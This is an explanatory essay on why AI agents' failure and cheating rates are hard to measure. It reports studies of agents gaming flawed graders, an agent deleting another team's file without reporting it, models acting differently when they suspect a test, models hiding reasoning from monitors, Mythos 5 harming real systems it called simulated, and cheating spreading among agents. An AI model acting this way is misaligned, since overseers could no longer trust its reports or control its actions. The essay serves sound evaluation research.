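A shop can tolerate some half refunds that should have been full, but it may go out of business if its agent publishes customers' bank details, even very rarely. By the formula for runs without failures, it takes about 3 million such runs to rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence. At $5 to $15 each, these runs would cost $15 million to $45 million. If a widely used agent makes 100 million runs a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures a day.

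Engineers of safety-critical software have known about this problem for decades. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined possible ways around this. One is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that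 the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

Companies that use one agent to check another face the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so they can't simply multiply the agents' failure rates. Suppose one agent errs once in 1,000 runs and its checker misses one error in 1,000. The pair will let through only one error in a million runs if the checker is no worse at spotting the first agent's usual mistakes than at spotting others.

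Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record justifies, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that a tester considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible at first, and then sees n runs without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is about

n / (n + m)

After 3 million clean runs, there is an even chance of another 3 million clean runs, but only a 3% chance that all of the next day's 100 million will be clean. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but that optimism then rests mainly on those reasons rather than on the clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini considered such reasons, including good engineering practice and the structure of the system, and concluded that combining the evidence helps, but not enough to justify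 claims of extreme reliability for complex software.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate it uses for comparison is 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, if the rate were similar to that of human drivers.

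Commercial fleets have since become much larger than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The national rate implies 1.4 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence about the cars' death rate. Serious injuries are more common, and Waymo counted about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. This is good evidence about injuries, but it suggests that the cars prevent deaths too only if the crashes they avoid include the deadly ones. The software also changed over those miles, so the data cover more than one version of the system.

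An AI company can collect experience much faster than a car company. At 100 million runs a day, it has 3 million runs within 45 minutes of releasing an agent. Its customers bear the risk during those runs, and the company has to notice the failures. Public reports are a poor substitute for counting failures across all runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported online, and a classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. The share of all runs that end in severe harm could be a million times smaller, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful or how many incidents went unreported.

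### When nobody knows what real use looks like

All of these calculations assume that the test runs come from the operational profile. For the refund agent, the shop can approximate it from old conversations. But the profile changes, and the failure rate changes with it. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of ordinary returns and 20% of complaints about broken parcels:

| | Ordinary returns | Broken parcels | Overall failure rate |
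|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the year | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| After Christmas | 70% | 30% | 6.7% |

The agent is the same in both rows. A tester who has recorded the failure rate for each kind of conversation can easily recompute the average for a new mix. This doesn't help with a kind of conversation that didn't exist before, such as complaints that customers' own AI agents write for them.

If a change of profile replaces at most 5% of the situations an agent faces, its failure rate can rise by at most five percentage points, because in the worst case it fails in all the new situations and in none of the old ones they replaced. This limit is reassuring for a shop that accepts failure rates of around 10%. But a rate of one in a million could rise to about one in 20, so after a small change in use, 3 million clean runs may no longer be evidence that failures are rare.

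A sample of tasks is much less informative about a general agent than about the refund agent. The same general agent may book flights for one user and reorganise a hospital's files for another, so its developer can't list the kinds of task beforehand. Users also change their requests in response to what an agent can do. When it becomes better at short tasks, they give it longer ones. If customers discover that a rare phrase gets them a full refund, they will soon use it more often.

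Some users deliberately look for weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records a November 2026 competition in which people trying to break 24 models' safeguards succeeded in 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on the model. Rates measured on such people don't apply to ordinary users, or vice versa.

For Pan and colleagues, the operating conditions in a reliability claim include the intended users, the expected inputs and tools, and how much these may drift or come under attack. They treat the evidence as expired when any of these conditions changes materially, or when someone changes the agent's model, prompt or tools. This rule is sound but hard to follow for an agent that updates itself, because they would treat each update as a new version that needs testing again. An agent that learned from every conversation would need new tests before the next one.

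Burden suggests measuring the hardest task an agent can reliably solve, which depends less on the profile than its average score does. An agent's average score on a set of mazes rises if the tester adds easy mazes, but the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve should stay the same. A tester who knows this size could predict how the agent will do on a new mix of mazes. The method requires a measure of difficulty that works for the agent, and tasks hard enough to find its limit.

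### When one task takes a whole day

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, uses a measure of this kind. It records how long people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. In the rest of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

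One reason is that long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer. If an agent solves about half of 31 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 18 percentage points either way. Running the agent more often on the same tasks hardly narrows this margin. The November update added longer tasks, but each one needs a design, a way to judge the result and, ideally, several experts who do it from start to finish. One person would need more than 70 working years to do 18,400 eight-hour tasks.

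Strong agents also solve most of the available tasks, so a few failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited.

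The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

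The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. METR's results are therefore better evidence about how fast agents are improving than about what a particular agent can do.

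Many long tasks have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. An expert has to judge each result in such a test, which keeps the sample small however cheap the runs become.

It is also uncertain how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam derived the METR-scale horizons from another index of model ability instead of measuring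 them, and the companies' tasks and ways of judging success differ from METR's. But a gap in this direction is plausible, because test tasks have to be self-contained and company work usually isn't.

### What a cheating rate estimates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat. It runs each model through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in each scenario in which the agent cheated, and averages these shares. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

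| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so anyone choosing between these two models for similar work has a good reason to prefer the one with 0.8%. A gap as small as that between 0.8% and 1.1% may be due to chance. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and 0.8% would be a single run.

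GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate on everyday tasks could be lower or higher than the 0.8% measured in the scenarios, and more runs of the same 25 scenarios wouldn't show which. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, so the scenarios presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than everyday work does. If one everyday task in 50 offered a tempting shortcut, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took it as often as it did in the scenarios, it would cheat on 1.3% of everyday tasks. The everyday rate could be higher than the scenario rate if some common kind of work has shortcuts that the researchers didn't think of.

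The average also does not show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a company whose work resembles that one scenario, the second agent is 25 times as likely to cheat.

Other measurements show how much a cheating rate depends on the tasks, instructions and audit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all the runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. When Kouremetis added a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant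 automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but four models cheated more.

The shop could get a more relevant figure by drawing a few hundred tasks at random from its own records, giving them to the agent in a copy of its systems, and having someone read the trajectories. If the agent cheated on none of 300 tasks, the shop could rule out a cheating rate above 1% for that mix of tasks, provided the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises the copy as a test.

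## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Every failure rate estimated from a sample rests on the assumption that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose the refund agent would fail in a share p_test of test conversations and a share p_use of real ones. The error in the tester's estimate p̂ then has two parts:

p̂ − p_use = (p̂ − p_test) + (p_test − p_use)

More test runs reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce the difference between the agent's failure rate in tests and its failure rate in use. If the agent fails 1% of the time in tests and 5% of the time with customers, the estimated failure rate will be near 1% after either 18,400 test runs or 18 million.

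Some of this difference may arise because the test conversations don't match the operational profile, and the shop can reduce it by choosing conversations that match more closely. The problem is harder if the agent can tell a test from real use and acts differently when tested.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

One line of code can make ordinary software behave differently under test than in use. If the shop's testers always use order numbers that begin with 999, a programmer can make the refund function pay those orders correctly and underpay all others. The function is still deterministic, and it passes every test.

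Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the car's software recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It then switched the engine to a cleaner mode. On the road it switched back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen had to recall 8.5 million cars in Europe alone (Gal, 2024, *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*).

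Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models that had met the emissions limit on laboratory rollers exceeded it many times over on the road. The researchers didn't need to know anything about the software to discover this, and they would have learned less from any number of further laboratory tests.

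Gal advises assuming that somebody is always trying to beat the test. He helped run a competition for software that marks brain tumours on scans, and entrants kept finding ways to raise their safety scores without making their tools safer. People did the cheating there and at Volkswagen, but a language model may respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it to, and there is no line of code behind that response for an inspector to find.

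### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is in a test. This does not by itself make a test misleading. Let s be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests, and m the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let f_T be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and f_R its failure rate when it thinks the situation is real. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

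p_test − p_use = (s − m) · (f_T − f_R)

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of tests (s) and 10% of real conversations (m), and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test (f_T) and 5% of the time when it doesn't (f_R). It then fails about 1.2% of tests and 4.6% of real conversations. The difference disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicions don't affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this property in its guidelines for Claude. The model may point out that it seems to be in a test, but should behave as if the consequences might be real.

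The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to look for remarks about tests in its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published results in December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, says that in 96% of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness until recently, but came close to American ones within a few months.

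The 96% is not the value of s in the formula, because a model may consider a possibility and then reject it. There is no matching figure for real use. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, and OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

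Testers can also question the model directly, but the answer may depend on how they ask. Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about actions it had taken in an earlier run. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

A third method is to look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading this activity and a judge who scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test contributed to a specific choice. As cheema reports, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

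This figure is more useful to a tester because it covers choices as well as suspicions. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction. For example, a refund agent that suspects a test might check the customer's identity more carefully, or skip the check because it assumes the customer is made up, and either change would count towards the 43%.

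### Experiments that change only the prompt

A tester can measure the effect on behaviour by running the same task with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test. This is another metamorphic relation, because the sentence shouldn't change the failure rate, whatever the right rate is.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. The added sentence was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." It reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. She or he also chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, and used it in only one environment.

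The result is a reason to doubt low cheating rates in general. On peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to be flawed, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. A comparison of cheating rates, such as Gray Swan's, could therefore partly reflect which models recognise the test scenarios.

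In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. In both, an agent in the middle of a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests underestimated their safety.

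Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation produced no significant change, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed their success rates substantially. Correct and incorrect purposes moved the rates in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A refund agent might similarly treat the broken parcel as a test of whether it sticks to the 30-day limit, and refuse a full refund that it would have given a real customer.

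This may help to explain peralice's result. The agent can learn from the added sentence both that it is in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose. An experiment that gave these two pieces of information in separate sentences could show which one matters. Until then, it seems safer for testers to ask what a model has inferred about a test's purpose, not only whether it has noticed the test.

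### When a model takes the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had acted on real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

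Anthropic first explained that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had rerun the model from earlier points in the runs, with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that a system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw one tool reply at a time, without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the reasoning in the incident as biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

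The same method showed that a single run can mislead. In another of the incidents, an internal research model identified its surroundings as real and stopped at once. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it carried on in most runs, so a tester who had only the original trajectory would have overestimated how reliably it stops.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. None of them combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Anthropic has since built a test that does. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did it only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The 30% may therefore overstate the danger, or the newer models may be making the same excuse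 that Mythos 5 had made on real systems.

AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 during an exercise in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often went ahead even in situations where it said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

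They advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. The advice seems right, because the models in the incidents wrote the same thing when it was false. If the refund agent sends money to a stranger in a test and explains that the shop is obviously fictional, the tester should record a failure.

In the formula, f_T can be lower or higher than f_R. A model that suspects a test may behave better because somebody is judging it, or worse because nobody can get hurt. A tester who knows only that the model suspects a test can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

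### Agents that behave differently in a team

An agent's behaviour can also change because other agents are present. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a file of their teammates' earlier solutions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check.

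| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Shared file with only honest solutions | 4% |
| Shared file with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Shared file with a cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

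Suppose a company tests one agent alone, measures a cheating rate of 7% and then deploys a team of 16. If the agents acted independently, about one would cheat on average, and the chance of at least one cheating would be 69%. If the automatic check accepts that agent's cheat and the others see it, then at Vaid's rate of 94%, about 14 of the other 15 would cheat in the next round. The 7% measurement was correct, but it applied to an agent that had no teammates' work to read.

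Testing the agents separately fails here because each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. When agents share verdicts, an oracle that accepts a wrong solution can also change what every other agent does next, whereas in ordinary testing it makes only one verdict wrong.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous solutions of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit didn't persist there. It did persist in a different experiment, where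 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But agents can start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving mathematical statements. One found that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones.

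Vaid recommends that tests let agents see other agents' graded work. This takes little work when testing a single agent, since the tester can write the shared file by hand, but the tester has to think of including an example of cheating. Running the whole team of agents would also reveal influences that nobody had thought of, but each run would cost many times more.

### Bringing the test closer to real use

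One remedy is to make test environments more realistic, so that agents find fewer signs of a test. For the refund agent, this could mean a copy of the real order database, customers who make typing mistakes, and order numbers that don't all begin with 999. Anthropic's recreated exercise identified Mythos 5 as the most dangerous of the models tested, which the earlier tests had failed to do, but the newer models still recognised the simulation. Testers also have to keep improving the realism as new models appear, since details that fooled one version may not fool the next.

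Testers can avoid inventing customers by replaying real conversations. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI introduced in June 2026. OpenAI samples past conversations with released models and has an unreleased model answer them. The requests are genuine and arrive in realistic proportions, so they give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

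Like other recordings, a past conversation can't be replayed any further once the new agent departs from it, for instance by asking the customer a different question. The tester then needs a simulated customer and simulated tools, and either can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Past conversations also contain only the requests people made to the old version.

Monitoring after release observes real use directly, as the instruments in the Volkswagens did. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, and the filters on one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill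 and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has begun, which is acceptable for wrong refunds but not for every kind of harm. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to that of King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still had power over them. If an agent would misbehave only once nobody could stop it, neither testing nor monitoring would reveal this in time.

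For common failures, though, the shop can measure the difference between test and use. Suppose the agent fails 20 of 1,000 test conversations, and a member of staff who checks 300 random real ones finds 18 failures. The 95% intervals for the failure rate are 1.3% to 3.1% in tests and 3.8% to 9.3% in real use, so the tests underestimate how often the agent fails in use. Another 99,000 test runs with the same failure rate would narrow the first interval to between 1.9% and 2.1%, but that range would still be too low for real use. Checking another 300 real conversations would be far more useful because it would narrow the second interval.

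## Searching for failures instead of sampling for them

If the shop's staff check 600 real conversations, they learn a lot about failures that happen 5% of the time, but they have only a 0.6% chance of seeing one that happens once in 100,000 conversations. To find a failure that rare, a tester has to search for it by choosing the situations most likely to produce it.

Searching can show that a failure exists, but sampling is needed to estimate how often it occurs. Suppose a tester writes messages meant to make the refund agent reveal another customer's bank details, and the 400th message works. The developers now know that the agent can do this and can start fixing it. They don't know how often it will happen with customers, because the rate of one in 400 applies only to the tester's messages, and customers don't write like the tester.

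### Treating the environment as an opponent

A program can search for failures by controlling whatever is random in the system's environment and trying to make the system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their height. ACAS X was due to replace an older system called TCAS. The researchers looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

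Each simulated encounter starts with aircraft on courses that could bring them close together. The opponent decides how the pilots fly until ACAS X gives an instruction, which they begin to follow after five seconds. At the end, the opponent receives a score:

near collision: R + Σ ln p(x_t)

no near collision: −d + Σ ln p(x_t)

Here x_t is what the pilots do at step t, p is its likelihood under a statistical model of real flights, R is a large reward and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The distance lets the search distinguish a miss by 600 feet from a miss by 6,000 feet and build on the closer one. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, so among all paths to a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest score. Without the likelihood term, the search could return absurd cases, such as two pilots swerving into each other at the last second,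 which no system could prevent.

The search ran 2,000 simulations for each two-aircraft encounter, mostly repeating choices that had scored well and sometimes trying new ones. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program, but the search didn't need access to its internals. The search picked a random seed for every step, so the list of seeds was enough to replay any failure.

It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one. In some three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and all three got the same instruction, so they came closer without gaining vertical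 separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the opponent chose the pilots' actions. To estimate a rate, the developers had sampled a set of about 6 million simulated encounters, in which there were 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 with TCAS. Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X is therefore safer on average but still fails in some encounters that TCAS handles, which the averages don't show. The shop could search in the same way for conversations that the old version of its agent got right and a new version gets wrong.

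For the refund agent, the opponent would choose the customer's messages and the tools' delays. Distance to a failure is harder to define, since a polite refusal isn't obviously closer to a leak than a rude one. The tester could give partial scores for steps toward a leak, such as opening another customer's record. But if an agent misbehaves only after reading three particular words in a row, and reading just two of them has no effect, no score can guide the search and the tester can only guess.

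### Dangerous moments and impossible tasks

Most of a run may be too easy to reveal an agent's failures, so Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the dangerous moments first. They tested agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Their search plays the game without the agent, going back to try another action whenever Mario dies, until it reaches the goal. The states it returns to are called boundary states, where Mario can still survive but one wrong action dooms him. The tester then puts the agent at or near each boundary state and counts how often it fails.

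For the refund agent, a boundary state might be the moment after a payment has timed out, when the next action determines whether the customer is paid twice. The method collects boundary states along only one successful route, and *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that it may miss dangers elsewhere in a complex environment.

A search can also produce tasks that nobody could complete. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes failures on these tasks from the agent's own errors. AIProbe generates 10,000 varied tasks and gives each to a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task in the simulator. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If no sequence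 of actions works, the task is impossible.

The researchers also planted defects in the agents, by hiding information the agents needed and giving them a flawed reward. The table shows averages over ten sets of tasks:

| Environment | Tasks the planner solved | Impossible tasks | Errors of the original agent | Errors with both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava (cross a grid safely) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
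| Three agents that must not collide | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 |
| ACAS Xu (a relative of ACAS X) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 |

In the lava environment, the agent made no errors, but a tester who blamed it for every failure would have reported 6,815. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks, so nobody knows whether those tasks were possible.

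AIProbe needs a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Mehta and colleagues had to leave a walking robot out of this comparison because its simulator didn't do this. The planner has an advantage over the agent because it can try an action, see the result and start again. A planner for the refund agent could discover by trial that €80 is the expected answer, even if nothing in the agent's records shows that the parcel arrived broken. The agent's decision not to pay €80 would then look like an error even though it was reasonable.

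### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling uses a search to estimate a rate. The tester makes failures more common than they are in real use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. If F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) · Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

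Suppose refund payments time out in one conversation in 1,000, and the agent then pays twice with probability 0.2. The true failure rate is 0.0002, or one in 5,000, and there is an 82% chance that 1,000 ordinary test conversations include no double payment. The tester therefore makes the payment time out in half of the 1,000 conversations, and sees about 100 double payments. Time-outs were 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure:

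(100 · 0.001/0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0002

The random error of this estimate is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 conversations to be as precise.

The method underestimates the failure rate if the tester has made only one kind of failure common. Suppose the agent also pays twice whenever a customer opens two chat windows, which one customer in 1,000 does. The true failure rate is then about 0.0012. If the test never includes two windows, the estimate stays at 0.0002 no matter how many runs the tester adds.

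Opening two windows in the test as often as customers do doesn't help much. The estimate from 1,000 runs still has a 61% chance of being close to 0.0002. Otherwise it jumps to 0.0022 or more, because a double payment without a time-out counts as about two failures instead of 1/500 of one. The estimate is right on average over many such tests, but a single test will probably give a sixth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%.

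### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested such methods where they could check the answers. They asked how often a small model would choose a particular token after random input of a given kind, such as jumbled English words. They measured each token's probability on 4.3 billion random inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

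Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that make the token more likely. Another recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion combinations without searching for failures. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination, and both beat plain sampling.

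But importance sampling depends on finding the right inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random. No practical search can find a text that produces a given number, but we can easily estimate the probability that a random text produces it, which is about one in 2^256.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of exactly zero. The 2024 comparison had no such zeros because it adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't know in practice.

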